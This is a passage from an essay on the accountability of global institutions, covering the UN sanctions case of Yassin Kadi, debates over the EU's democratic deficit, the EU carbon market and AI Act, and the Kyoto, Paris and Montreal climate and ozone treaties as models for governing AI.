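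Grant and Keohane still conclude that the organisations critics most often call unaccountable, such as the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, are generally more accountable than companies, campaign groups, dictatorships or informal networks of regulators. Governments supervise these organisations closely and can withhold their money. But the organisations answer mainly to powerful states. Grant and Keohane also cite a 2003 study by the One World Trust that is less favourable to their ranking. It rated five multilateral organisations, six companies and seven campaign groups, and found no significant difference between the three types.

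Watchdogs can also be wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that an installation Shell was about to dump at sea contained 5,000 tonnes of oil. Greenpeace later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure. This correction was an example of peer accountability, but it came after Greenpeace's campaign had badly damaged Shell's reputation.

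Accountability mechanisms are weakest against the most powerful. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American attack on Iraq. The United States did not depend on these countries for money, and its leaders had strong support at home, so criticism from abroad had little effect on them.

### A right to rule without a world election

Buchanan and Keohane ask what, other than elections, would give a global institution the right to rule. They argue that the consent of states is not enough, because a government that abuses its own citizens cannot confer legitimacy it lacks. They also argue that global democracy should not be required, since the world has neither the political structure nor the public for it. Waiting for global democracy would mean forgoing benefits that states cannot provide alone.

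Their alternative, which they call the Complex Standard, starts from a presumption that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It should also meet three substantive criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better.
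- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct does not depart egregiously from its own procedures and goals.

The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme illustrates a failure of integrity. It let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Critics charged that the UN had not followed its own accountability procedures.

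An institution has a stronger claim to rule the more criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them, but it does not have to meet every one perfectly. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it meets them, so Buchanan and Keohane also require it to justify its policies publicly and release the information that critics need. They compare an institution that refuses to do this with a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic inspect the car, which gives a buyer reason to assume the worst. Critics must also be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including whose interests count and who gets to judge.

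Buchanan and Keohane expect campaign groups and independent experts to do most of the monitoring, while national legislatures impose the sanctions. Sanctions therefore depend on the same weak chain of influence from voters to the secretariat, though legislators would at least know more when they acted. This arrangement protects important parts of democracy, such as public reasoning and equal concern for people's basic interests, but it does not give everyone an equal say or let the public dismiss anyone.

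Brock (2011), in *Global Governance*, is more willing to call such an arrangement democratic. She argues that a system can claim good democratic credentials if it serves people's interests effectively and is suitably accountable. Her argument is plausible where people broadly agree on their interests, but harder to accept for AI, where they disagree about whether to give up some benefits to reduce a risk. A vote is one way to settle that disagreement.

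### The man on the Security Council's list

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Every UN member had to freeze his assets. The committee, made up of delegates from the Council's fifteen members, gave Kadi no hearing, and he could not appeal its decision to any court. The EU applied the freeze through its own regulation, which he could challenge in the EU courts.

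In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi. Nobody had told him what the decision was based on, so he could not defend himself. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* recounts that the Court kept the freeze in force for three months so the EU could correct its procedure. The UN committee then allowed the EU to send Kadi a summary of the reasons, which centred on a foundation he had created and directed. He replied, and the European Commission listed him again. The relisting was the 101st amendment to the regulation, according to the CJEU's *Commission v Kadi* (2013).

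The EU's General Court annulled the new listing in 2010. It insisted on a "full and rigorous" review of the evidence as well as the procedure, according to the Court's own summary in Carter-Ruck's *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release 18 July 2013* (2013). The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed but lost in July 2013. A case note, *Commission v. Kadi*, reports that the Court of Justice found most of the reasons specific enough for Kadi to answer, but nobody produced evidence to support them once he had disputed them.

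Meanwhile, in December 2009, the Security Council had created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who collects information from governments, hears from the person on the list and reports to the committee. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the removal takes effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member refers the case to the full Council. Kadi applied, and the committee removed him in October 2012, after eleven years on the list.

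This was a real improvement, because people on this list can now learn at least part of the case against them and put their side to the Ombudsperson, who is outside the committee and whose recommendation is hard to ignore. But the Ombudsperson is not a judge and cannot force a government to hand over secret evidence. According to the legal blog Opinio Juris, the Court of Justice still found in its 2013 judgment that the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The office also covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, not the Council's other sanctions lists.

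Kadi's case also shows that correcting a decision is different from holding someone responsible for it. He regained access to his money, but the judgments imposed no penalty on the governments that had listed him without showing their evidence. The EU courts could not annul the UN listing itself, but they had influence because they could stop the EU from carrying it out. National courts might control a global AI authority in the same way, by refusing to enforce decisions made without a fair procedure. But if each country's courts applied their own test, a company might be allowed to train a model in one country but not in another. The courts' power to refuse would protect people from the authority but make it less able to bind everyone.

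The veto limits accountability further. If a committee member refers a name to the full Council, the freeze continues until the Council decides, and any of the five permanent members can block the name's removal. Those members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto sanctions against themselves and any Charter amendment that would abolish the veto. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw its troops from Ukraine. Two months later the General Assembly decided to hold a debate after every veto. A permanent member now faces public questions, which is some accountability, but the Assembly cannot overturn the veto or remove the member. If an AI inspectorate had to rely on the Security Council for serious penalties, as the IAEA does, the United States and China could each block penalties against their own companies.

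### Who authorised the AI companies?

AI has no central authority of this kind yet. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) describe AI governance as a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no clear centre. Citing a Council of Europe inventory, they report that international organisations launched 166 initiatives to govern AI between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. It is hard for citizens to know which of so many bodies to question.

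In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal object to judging AI governance only by its results, such as whether it prevents biased systems or human extinction, because this assumes that somebody has already chosen the goals. They argue that AI governance is democratic only if the people AI affects have a direct or indirect say on equal terms and decide its goals together.

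Anyone who makes rules on behalf of others needs authorisation. Authorisation can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when elected governments appoint members of the European Commission. Erman and Furendal call a body with such authorisation a "democratic agent". They use the less demanding term "agent of democracy" for an actor that strengthens values such as transparency and accountability, whether or not anyone has authorised it to make decisions.

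At best, technology companies can be agents of democracy. They have epistemic authority, because governments rely on their research to understand AI, and market authority, because their investments shape what gets built, but neither kind comes from the public. Even if a company faithfully passed on citizens' concerns to an international organisation, it would still represent only itself. Erman and Furendal accept that involving companies may lead to better rules, but not more democratic ones. They also warn that a company's public commitment to democratic values may be "ethics washing", meant to win customers' trust.

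Amodei's 2026 plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would supply information that the public lacks, and shared limits would supply a standard. But if the companies choose the evaluators and write the limits, citizens have no part in the judgment and no power to impose sanctions. Karpf objects to letting the companies set their own pace largely because citizens have not authorised them to do so. A US law would provide that authorisation only from Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population. By Sharman's principle that people should have a say in proportion to their stakes, one electorate should not decide alone about a worldwide AI risk.

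The UN's scientific panel on AI has a broader mandate, from the General Assembly, but that authorisation is indirect and comes partly from unelected governments.

Erman and Furendal see more promise in delegating tasks to civil society groups, and perhaps to expert bodies. Their model is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors compliance with the laws of war under a mandate from the Geneva Conventions. States could give an AI evaluator a similar mandate by treaty. Companies could then no longer choose their own evaluator or end an inspection when the findings became embarrassing. Governments would still have to impose any penalty.

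## What does the European Union show?

The European Union makes laws for about 450 million people in 27 countries, including on climate change and AI. It is the closest existing example of a global authority that governs both, so its record is the best evidence of how much control citizens can keep over such an authority.

### From proposal to court

Most EU laws pass through five stages, and a citizen has some way of intervening at each.

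1. **Proposal.** The European Commission, which has one member from each country, writes the draft. With few exceptions, nobody else can. The Commission usually invites comments from the public beforehand. A million citizens from at least seven countries can also ask it for a law, but it may refuse if it gives reasons.
2. **Amendment.** The draft goes to the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) citizens elect, and to the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit. Both can change it. If a third of national parliaments object within eight weeks that states should handle the matter themselves, the Commission has to reconsider. Citizens can lobby their MEPs and their own government.
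3. **Adoption.** Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle the text in private meetings. Parliament and the Council must then both approve it, the Council by the majority of states and population described earlier. Voters can punish MEPs at the next European election and ministers at the next national one.
4. **Enforcement.** A regulation applies directly in every country, while a directive sets a result that each country must achieve through its own laws. National authorities do most of the enforcing in both cases. Anyone can complain to the Commission about a government that breaks EU law, and the Commission can take that government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine it.
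5. **Judicial review.** Governments can ask the Court to annul a law. Citizens can generally do so only if the law concerns them directly and individually. Otherwise they have to start in a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice.

Under the rule about individual concern, people cannot go directly to the EU courts to challenge a law over a harm that affects everyone. In 2018, families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji asked the EU courts to annul parts of three climate laws because they thought the targets were too weak. The Court of Justice dismissed their case in 2021 without deciding whether they were right. Climate change affects almost everyone in some way, so the families could not show that the laws singled them out. Yassin Kadi could challenge the freeze on his assets because his name was on the list.

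### The carbon market

The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS), launched in 2005, limits emissions from power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe. It covers around 40 per cent of the EU's emissions, according to Dwyer's (2026) *Q&A*, a briefing for the website Carbon Brief. ICAP's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* gives about 35 per cent, and explains that the share has shrunk as power stations have become cleaner.

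The EU sets a cap on total emissions and issues a matching number of allowances, each permitting one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Every year companies must hand in enough allowances to cover their emissions. They buy about 57 per cent of the allowances at auction, get the rest free, and can trade them.

Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes and each hold 90 allowances. The first can cut emissions for €30 a tonne and the second for €120. If each cut 10 tonnes, the cuts would cost €1,500. But if allowances sell for €70, the first factory gains by cutting 20 tonnes and selling its 10 spare allowances, and the second gains by buying them. Emissions still fall by 20 tonnes, but the cuts cost €600. A company that has too few allowances pays a fine of €100 for each missing one, adjusted for inflation, and still has to make up the shortfall.

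The early years of the system are a small test of whether states need a common authority. At first each government set its own national cap. Together they issued more allowances than companies needed to cover their emissions, and by 2007 the allowances were worthless. The European Commission attributes the surplus to a lack of reliable data. Governments also had an obvious reason to be generous to their own industries, the same temptation as in the example of the ten countries. A single EU-wide cap replaced the national ones in 2013. After reforms tightened supply, the price of allowances rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80.

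In 2024 power stations and factories in the system emitted about 1,033 million tonnes, almost 50 per cent less than in 2005, according to Agence Europe's *ETS* (2025). The cap was not the only cause. The recession after 2008 cut emissions by more than anyone had planned, and wind and solar power became far cheaper. The fall also slowed to around 2 per cent in 2025. Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, attributes most of that year's drop in German industrial emissions to a weak economy. Still, the cap legally limits companies' total emissions over the years to the allowances available to them, which national pledges under the UN climate treaties cannot do.

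It therefore matters who can raise the cap. In March 2026 ten governments, including those of Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the system an "existential risk" to key industries. Spain, the Netherlands and five others later urged the Commission not to gut it. Under the present law, the cap falls each year from 2028 by 4.4 per cent of a fixed historical quantity, so it loses the same number of tonnes each year and reaches zero in 2039. On 17 July the Commission proposed reducing the rate to 3.7 per cent from 2031 and 1.7 per cent from 2036. Its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) defends this by saying that the present path goes further than the EU's climate law requires. The campaign group WWF estimates that the change would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes of emissions.

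In early December, Parliament's environment committee voted 54 to 31 for steeper cuts in carbon allowances than the Commission had proposed, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026). The difference is modest, since the committee's rates would remove allowances equal to just over 30 per cent of the historical quantity between 2031 and 2040, compared with 27 per cent under the Commission's. The full Parliament was due to vote later that month and would then have to agree a text with the member states' governments.

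This can be read as democratic control at work, since elected governments complained and the Commission gave way. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants a supranational body to hold to a limit when governments are tempted to relax it. An EU government can no longer relax such a limit on its own, but a large enough majority of governments still can.

Some of the bargaining also happens in private. Before the July proposal, the Commission had to update the benchmarks that set how many free allowances each industry gets. It used an implementing act, a detailed rule that national officials approve in committee without a vote in Parliament. The public had four weeks to comment on the draft. In June, the governments approved it in return for a promise of more free allowances. Makuch (2026), in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*, had to get the result from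 diplomats from three countries.

A second carbon market, covering road fuel and heating for buildings, is due to start in 2028. Households will notice it in the price of petrol, so voters may take more interest in it than in the first.

### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft regulated uses of AI, banning a few, such as some forms of social scoring, and placing strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that help choose job applicants or assess credit. In 2023, Parliament pressed for rules on general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules, and the institutions reached a compromise that December after three days of talks. Parliament passed the Act by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its provisions applying in stages.

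Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code explaining how to comply, with input from about a thousand participants, but Meta refused to sign it.

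National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission's AI Office supervises these models. The Commission can demand access to a model, order its withdrawal from the European market and, from August 2026, fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the Commission an existing example of the binding agency on the third rung of the ladder. It can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it cannot stop an American company from training one in Texas. The Act also excludes military and national security uses.

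The EU began to change the Act before much of it applied. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Parliament and ministers adopted the change in June 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The amendment also widened the AI Office's enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child abuse.

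The original Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and the models that now cause most concern became prominent halfway through. The amendment took only eight months, so the EU can move fairly quickly when the Commission, Parliament and most governments agree. In this case, they agreed mainly to ask less of companies for a while. Eight months would still be slow if Amodei is right about how fast AI agents could become dangerous.

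A job applicant who expected protection from August 2026 has to wait another sixteen months. She could have written to her MEP about the delay, but voters had no chance to support or oppose it in a European election. The last election before the vote on the delay was in 2024, when it had not yet been proposed.

### Can voters throw anyone out?

Critics say that the EU has a democratic deficit, a gap between the power it holds and the control citizens have over it. *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (Moravcsik, 2002) replies that the EU holds less power than these critics think. It had no police or army, its revenue could not exceed about 1.3 per cent of its members' economic output, and it employed about one-fortieth as many civilians as the comparable part of the US federal government. The EU also needs agreement from so many institutions that it can hardly act against a broad majority.

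Moravcsik argues that citizens control the EU in two ways. They elect Parliament directly, and they elect the national governments that sit in the Council, which can recall or re-instruct their representatives at any time. He isn't troubled that few people take part in European politics, because the EU wasn't mainly responsible for any of the five issues that mattered most to voters in most western European countries, which were health care, education, law and order, pensions and taxes. He does admit some faults, above all that the European Central Bank is more independent of politicians than any national central bank he knows of.

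Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix answered him in 2006 in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*. They accept that EU policies may be close to what the average European voter wants, and that courts and food safety agencies should be independent. But a kindly dictator might also give people what they want, and his subjects could not make him continue or ensure that his successor was kind too. A democracy needs competition between leaders with rival programmes, which the EU does not offer. National elections are about national issues, and voters mostly use European elections to punish their national government. They therefore never get to choose between two directions for the EU or dismiss the people who set the present one.

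They add that voters work out what they want partly by listening to politicians argue. If no party campaigns on an issue, voters will seem indifferent to it, so their apathy cannot justify the lack of political competition over it. Without an official opposition within the EU, people who dislike its policies are likely to turn against the EU itself.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that experts should decide EU policy because the EU mostly corrects market failures, which can leave everyone better off. Follesdal and Hix reply that many EU rules create winners and losers, and the carbon market supports their point. When a steelworks gets a free allowance, the government loses money it could have raised by selling that allowance and spent on insulating homes. An engineer can calculate how much carbon a modern steelworks emits but has no special authority on who should pay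 for it.

Both sides can use the turnout figures to support their case. Turnout at European elections fell from 62 per cent in 1979 to under 43 per cent in 2014, then recovered to about 51 per cent in 2019 and 2024. In 2024 it ranged from 89 per cent in Belgium, where voting is compulsory, to 21 per cent in Croatia. Moravcsik would say that most people reasonably have other priorities, while Follesdal and Hix would say that the elections gave voters nothing to decide.

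Votes in European Parliament elections also don't count equally. Germany has 96 of the 720 seats, about one for every 870,000 people. Malta has 6, about one for every 95,000, so a Maltese citizen has roughly nine times the representation of a German. The gap between Tuvalu and India would be far larger in a body with one vote per country, and the Council's population rule gives large countries back some of the weight they lose in Parliament. Citizens of large countries seem to tolerate the inequality, though it is hard to know whether many are aware of it.

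Follesdal and Hix suggested an open contest for the presidency of the Commission, and the EU has partly tried this. In 2014 the European parties named lead candidates, and the national governments nominated Jean-Claude Juncker, whose party had come first. In 2019 they nominated Ursula von der Leyen, who had not been a lead candidate. She was her party's lead candidate in 2024 and won a second term, but she did not stand for a seat in Parliament, so her name was not on any ballot. The governments still choose the nominee, and Parliament can only accept or reject their choice.

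Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission, and some of its members have repeatedly tried to do so. The results below come from the European Parliament's *MEPs reject motion of censure against the European Commission* and *MEPs reject motions of censure against the European Commission*, and from HowTheyVote.eu's *Motion of censure on the Commission* (2026).

| Motion | For | Against | Abstaining |
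|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 175 | 360 | 18 |
| October 2025, from Patriots for Europe | 179 | 378 | 37 |
| October 2025, from The Left | 133 | 383 | 78 |
| January 2026 | 165 | 390 | 10 |

None of these motions won more than about a third of the votes cast, and a motion needs two-thirds to pass. The July motion was the first since 2014, and the MEP behind it complained of opaque decisions and the cost of the EU's climate bureaucracy (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Parliament has never passed a censure motion, but the threat of one helped force Jacques Santer's Commission to resign in 1999, after a report on fraud and mismanagement.

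These votes give citizens some accountability, since von der Leyen had to defend herself in public and anyone can look up how each MEP voted. But a motion to dismiss the Commission does not specify a replacement, and the nationalist right and the radical left would be unlikely to agree on one. Such a motion is therefore more a remedy for misconduct than a way to change the EU's direction. Follesdal and Hix still have the stronger argument on that central point, even though Parliament now has an equal say over far more laws than when they wrote. Moravcsik's defence also weakens as the EU takes on petrol prices and frontier AI, because he had dull technical matters in mind.

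### Several peoples, one law

Follesdal and Hix hope that a European people might form gradually through electoral competition. Another school thinks this is unnecessary and calls the EU a "demoicracy", a system in which several peoples govern together without becoming a single people.

It is hard to explain how a people can be the author of a law that its own government opposed, as Sweden's did when it was one of the six that voted against the Nature Restoration Law. In *Deflating the Problem of Democratic Deficit by Reconceptualising the Agential Role*, Flanagan looks for an answer in the theory of group agency. He proposes that a group decides by the procedure that most of its members prefer. This combines two existing views, that a group decides on whatever most of its members prefer and that it decides by whatever procedure all its members prefer.

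Suppose most Swedes support a constitution that lets EU majorities settle certain questions. On this view, the nature law is then Sweden's own act, whatever Swedes think of its content. It is also the act of the Danes and the Portuguese if most of them support their own constitutions, which give the EU the same role. The law can therefore be the act of several peoples at once, without requiring a single European people.

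This fits some of the facts about the EU rather well. It can explain why losing a vote in Brussels need not feel like foreign rule. It can also explain why Britain's position changed in 2016, when 52 per cent of voters chose to leave, since they had withdrawn support from the lawmaking procedure rather than from one law.

But people can support a procedure without controlling those who run it. Most Swedes might be content with the EU's constitution and still have no way to replace a Commission whose policies they dislike. A popular dictatorship would also seem to pass the test. Flanagan's idea answers the complaint that there is no European demos better than the complaint that there is no European opposition.

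### What would change at the world level

Parts of the European arrangement could work on a larger scale. A world body could have a narrow mandate, need large majorities for its decisions, publish its votes and answer to courts. It could also correct its mistakes through ordinary legislation, as the EU did with the AI Act's timetable. That is much easier than amending the UN Charter. Other parts depend on conditions that the world does not meet.

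The EU admits only democracies. Moravcsik's account of its accountability relies mainly on elected governments, and Flanagan's test works only if people can say freely whether they support their constitution. Neither condition holds in a country like China, which would have to take part in any serious limit on AI. Even the EU has trouble responding when a member becomes less democratic. The European Parliament began proceedings against Hungary in 2018 over threats to the rule of law, but a state can lose its vote only if all the other governments agree that it has seriously and persistently broken the EU's values.

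States can also leave the EU, which is a strong protection against the tyranny that Arendt feared. Britain left in 2020, and no one sent troops to stop it. Its departure did little harm to the EU's climate policy, since Britain set up its own carbon market and has agreed in principle to link it to the EU's. Leaving a world limit on AI training would be much more damaging, because one large country outside the limit could restart the race to build more powerful AI. A right to leave protects people from the authority but also lets a state escape the limit, and the EU has never had to choose between preserving that right and keeping a state bound on a matter of survival.

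Finally, the EU relies on national governments for any force needed to enforce its decisions. When the Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop digging at the Turów coal mine in 2021, Poland kept digging. The Court imposed a fine of €500,000 a day, Poland refused to pay, and the Commission deducted about €68 million from Poland's EU funds. The mine stayed open, and Poland settled the dispute with the neighbouring Czech Republic. The EU could collect the fine only because Poland was receiving EU funds, and a world authority would not have that leverage over the United States.

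The EU's main leverage over companies is access to its market, since few developers want to lose 450 million potential customers. A world authority would have no market of its own, so it would need national governments to close theirs, including the governments of the countries where the companies are based.

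## What does climate governance show?

UN climate bodies have few of the EU's powers, and none can close a market, fine a government or pass a law. But almost every country has taken part in climate diplomacy, and since 1992 governments have tried several ways of deciding how much each country may emit.

### From shared aims to separate pledges

The members of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but did not agree on how much warming would be dangerous. Rich countries accepted a vague aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 replaced this aim with targets for industrialised countries, which promised to cut their average emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. The Paris Agreement of 2015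 called for targets from nearly every country but let each set its own.

| | Who sets a country's limit | What binds the country | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention (1992) | Nobody | Reporting emissions and taking some climate measures | Criticism from other governments |
| Kyoto (1997) | Governments negotiate it, with that country's consent | The target itself | The country owes the excess plus 30 per cent in the next period, and cannot sell emission permits |
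| Paris (2015) | The country | Filing a new pledge every five years and reporting on progress | A committee of experts offers help but cannot punish |

Under all three treaties, governments take joint decisions by consensus. A three-quarters majority can adopt an amendment if consensus fails, but the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

Kyoto looks the strictest of the three, but countries could avoid its penalty. A country that exceeded its limit by 10 million tonnes would have 13 million deducted from its limit for the next period. It also had to consent to that next limit, so it could hold out for a looser one or refuse any limit at all. Japan and Russia both declined a second limit. The amendment containing the second round of limits came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The compliance committee was firmer about record-keeping, and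 suspended Greece and several other countries from emissions trading until they corrected their records.

Kyoto also ran into the problem of needing wide participation. It could take effect only once countries with 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States refused, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

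The negotiators in Paris gave up binding targets partly to keep the United States in, since a treaty that imposed them would have needed approval from a hostile Senate. They made the procedure binding instead, and hoped publicity and a review every five years would push governments to promise more each time.

### What the pledges add up to

Climate pledges for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025, but only 13 parties met that date, and there is no penalty for being late. By the end of September, 60 of 193 had submitted or announced a pledge, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. The UN's latest count covers 154 countries that filed plans between January 2024 and August 2026, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

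Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' pledges with the emissions cuts needed to meet the temperature goals. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to its latest summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. On the best path it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires a 45 per cent cut in emissions by 2035, but the new pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent. Even if countries met all their targets, including those conditional on support such as foreign aid, emissions in 2035 would still be 16 billion tonnes above that path and 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C.

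UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under present policies, and 2.6°C if countries keep their latest pledges in full (Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026)). *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by the independent analysts at Climate Action Tracker, projects 2.7°C under present policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. The projection falls to 2.1°C if they also meet their binding long-term targets, and to 1.9°C in the most optimistic case, which counts every net-zero announcement.

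The pledges for the next nine years require little more than governments are already doing. Most of the improvement depends on promises for the middle of the century. The ministers who made those promises will have retired by then, so voters will often have nobody to punish if they are broken.

The treaties' effect on emissions is hard to measure, because emissions also depend on recessions, fuel prices and technology. But researchers can compare countries that had Kyoto targets with countries that didn't. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that a Kyoto target lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. They found no fall in its carbon footprint, though, which includes emissions from making the goods it imports. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler, using a different method in 2017, found little evidence that Kyoto had reduced emissions.

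The Paris Agreement is harder to study because nearly every state joined, which leaves no comparison group. UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Consistent with this, emissions growth slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. But changes in analysts' methods also affect the projections, and they accounted for 0.1°C of the drop in projected warming in UNEP's 2025 report (PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025)).

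Cheaper technology probably explains a good deal of the slowdown. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. But Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that government policies to expand the market caused about 60 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2012. These were national policies, in countries such as Germany and Japan, and they predate Paris. In the example of the ten countries, such policies would lower the cost of a cut instead of penalising countries that failed to make one. Paris may have encouraged governments to adopt more of them, but nobody has measured by how much.

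### How the ozone treaty got its power

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that states can accept more authority than this. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Like Kyoto, it followed a framework convention. Its members first planned to halve CFC use by the end of the century, but within five years they had decided to end rich countries' use almost entirely by 1996.

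They could move so quickly because of an unusual clause on "adjustments". Once the treaty covers a chemical, its members can tighten the limit by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. If 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote, a proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from developed ones. The new limit binds every member about six months later, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

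The meeting of the parties is therefore a supranational institution on this one subject. In practice, its members have agreed on every adjustment by consensus, so no country has yet had to obey a limit after losing a vote. The voting clause may still matter, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain from holding out.

The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members could not trade in the controlled chemicals with outsiders, or buy certain products containing them, unless the outsiders observed the same limits. A country that stayed out to make CFCs would lose most of its customers. This loss served the same purpose as the penalty in the ten-country example. Developing countries have had longer deadlines. They also have a fund, which the richer members agreed to create in 1990 because China and India objected that they could not afford the substitutes. The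 fund has since paid out several billion dollars. Seven developed and seven developing countries run it, and neither group can outvote the other.

When a country failed to meet its obligations, the other members helped it comply but also applied some pressure. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, members restricted its exports of the chemicals and supported funding to close its factories. Russia ended production in 2000.

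Detection was weaker. The protocol relies on governments' own reports, but it was scientists sampling the air who announced in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Another team traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

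The Montreal Protocol did not require a world government, because states gave its meeting of parties very little power. The meeting can tighten limits only on chemicals already in the treaty. Adding a new family of chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, as with the 2016 agreement on hydrofluorocarbons. A member can also leave on a year's notice, though none has.

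Ozone depletion was also an easier problem than climate change. A few companies made most CFCs, and substitutes soon appeared. American officials calculated that the United States would gain from phasing out CFCs even if it acted alone, mainly through fewer skin cancers, so the most powerful country had no reason to free ride and led the negotiations. Fossil fuels, by contrast, still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and several governments depend on revenue from selling them. The ozone treaty is good evidence that binding majority decisions can work globally, but much weaker evidence that states would accept them when they require large sacrifices.

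### Who can say no?

The climate convention's draft rules of procedure included an option for majority voting, but oil exporters and others objected. The members have never adopted the rules, and every conference since 1995 has applied the draft without its article on voting. Decisions therefore need consensus, which means that no government objects strongly enough to stop the chair from declaring the decision adopted. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican chair overruled Bolivia, the only country that still objected. A chair would find it much harder to overrule a bloc of large economies.

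The latest conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late and without adopting its main political text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Governments agreed on 36 other items, including some on finance and adaptation (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*).

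Accounts differ over who was responsible. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out when many developing countries would have accepted the draft. The European Parliament's research note *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a small group had first blocked any language on fossil fuels. Both accounts can be right, since under consensus either side can block the other. But citizens who want to hold a government to account have no roll call to consult, whereas a vote would have put each government's position on record. Ending the consensus rule also requires consensus, and the conference failed to settle an item on how the convention makes decisions, which now passes to the next conference.

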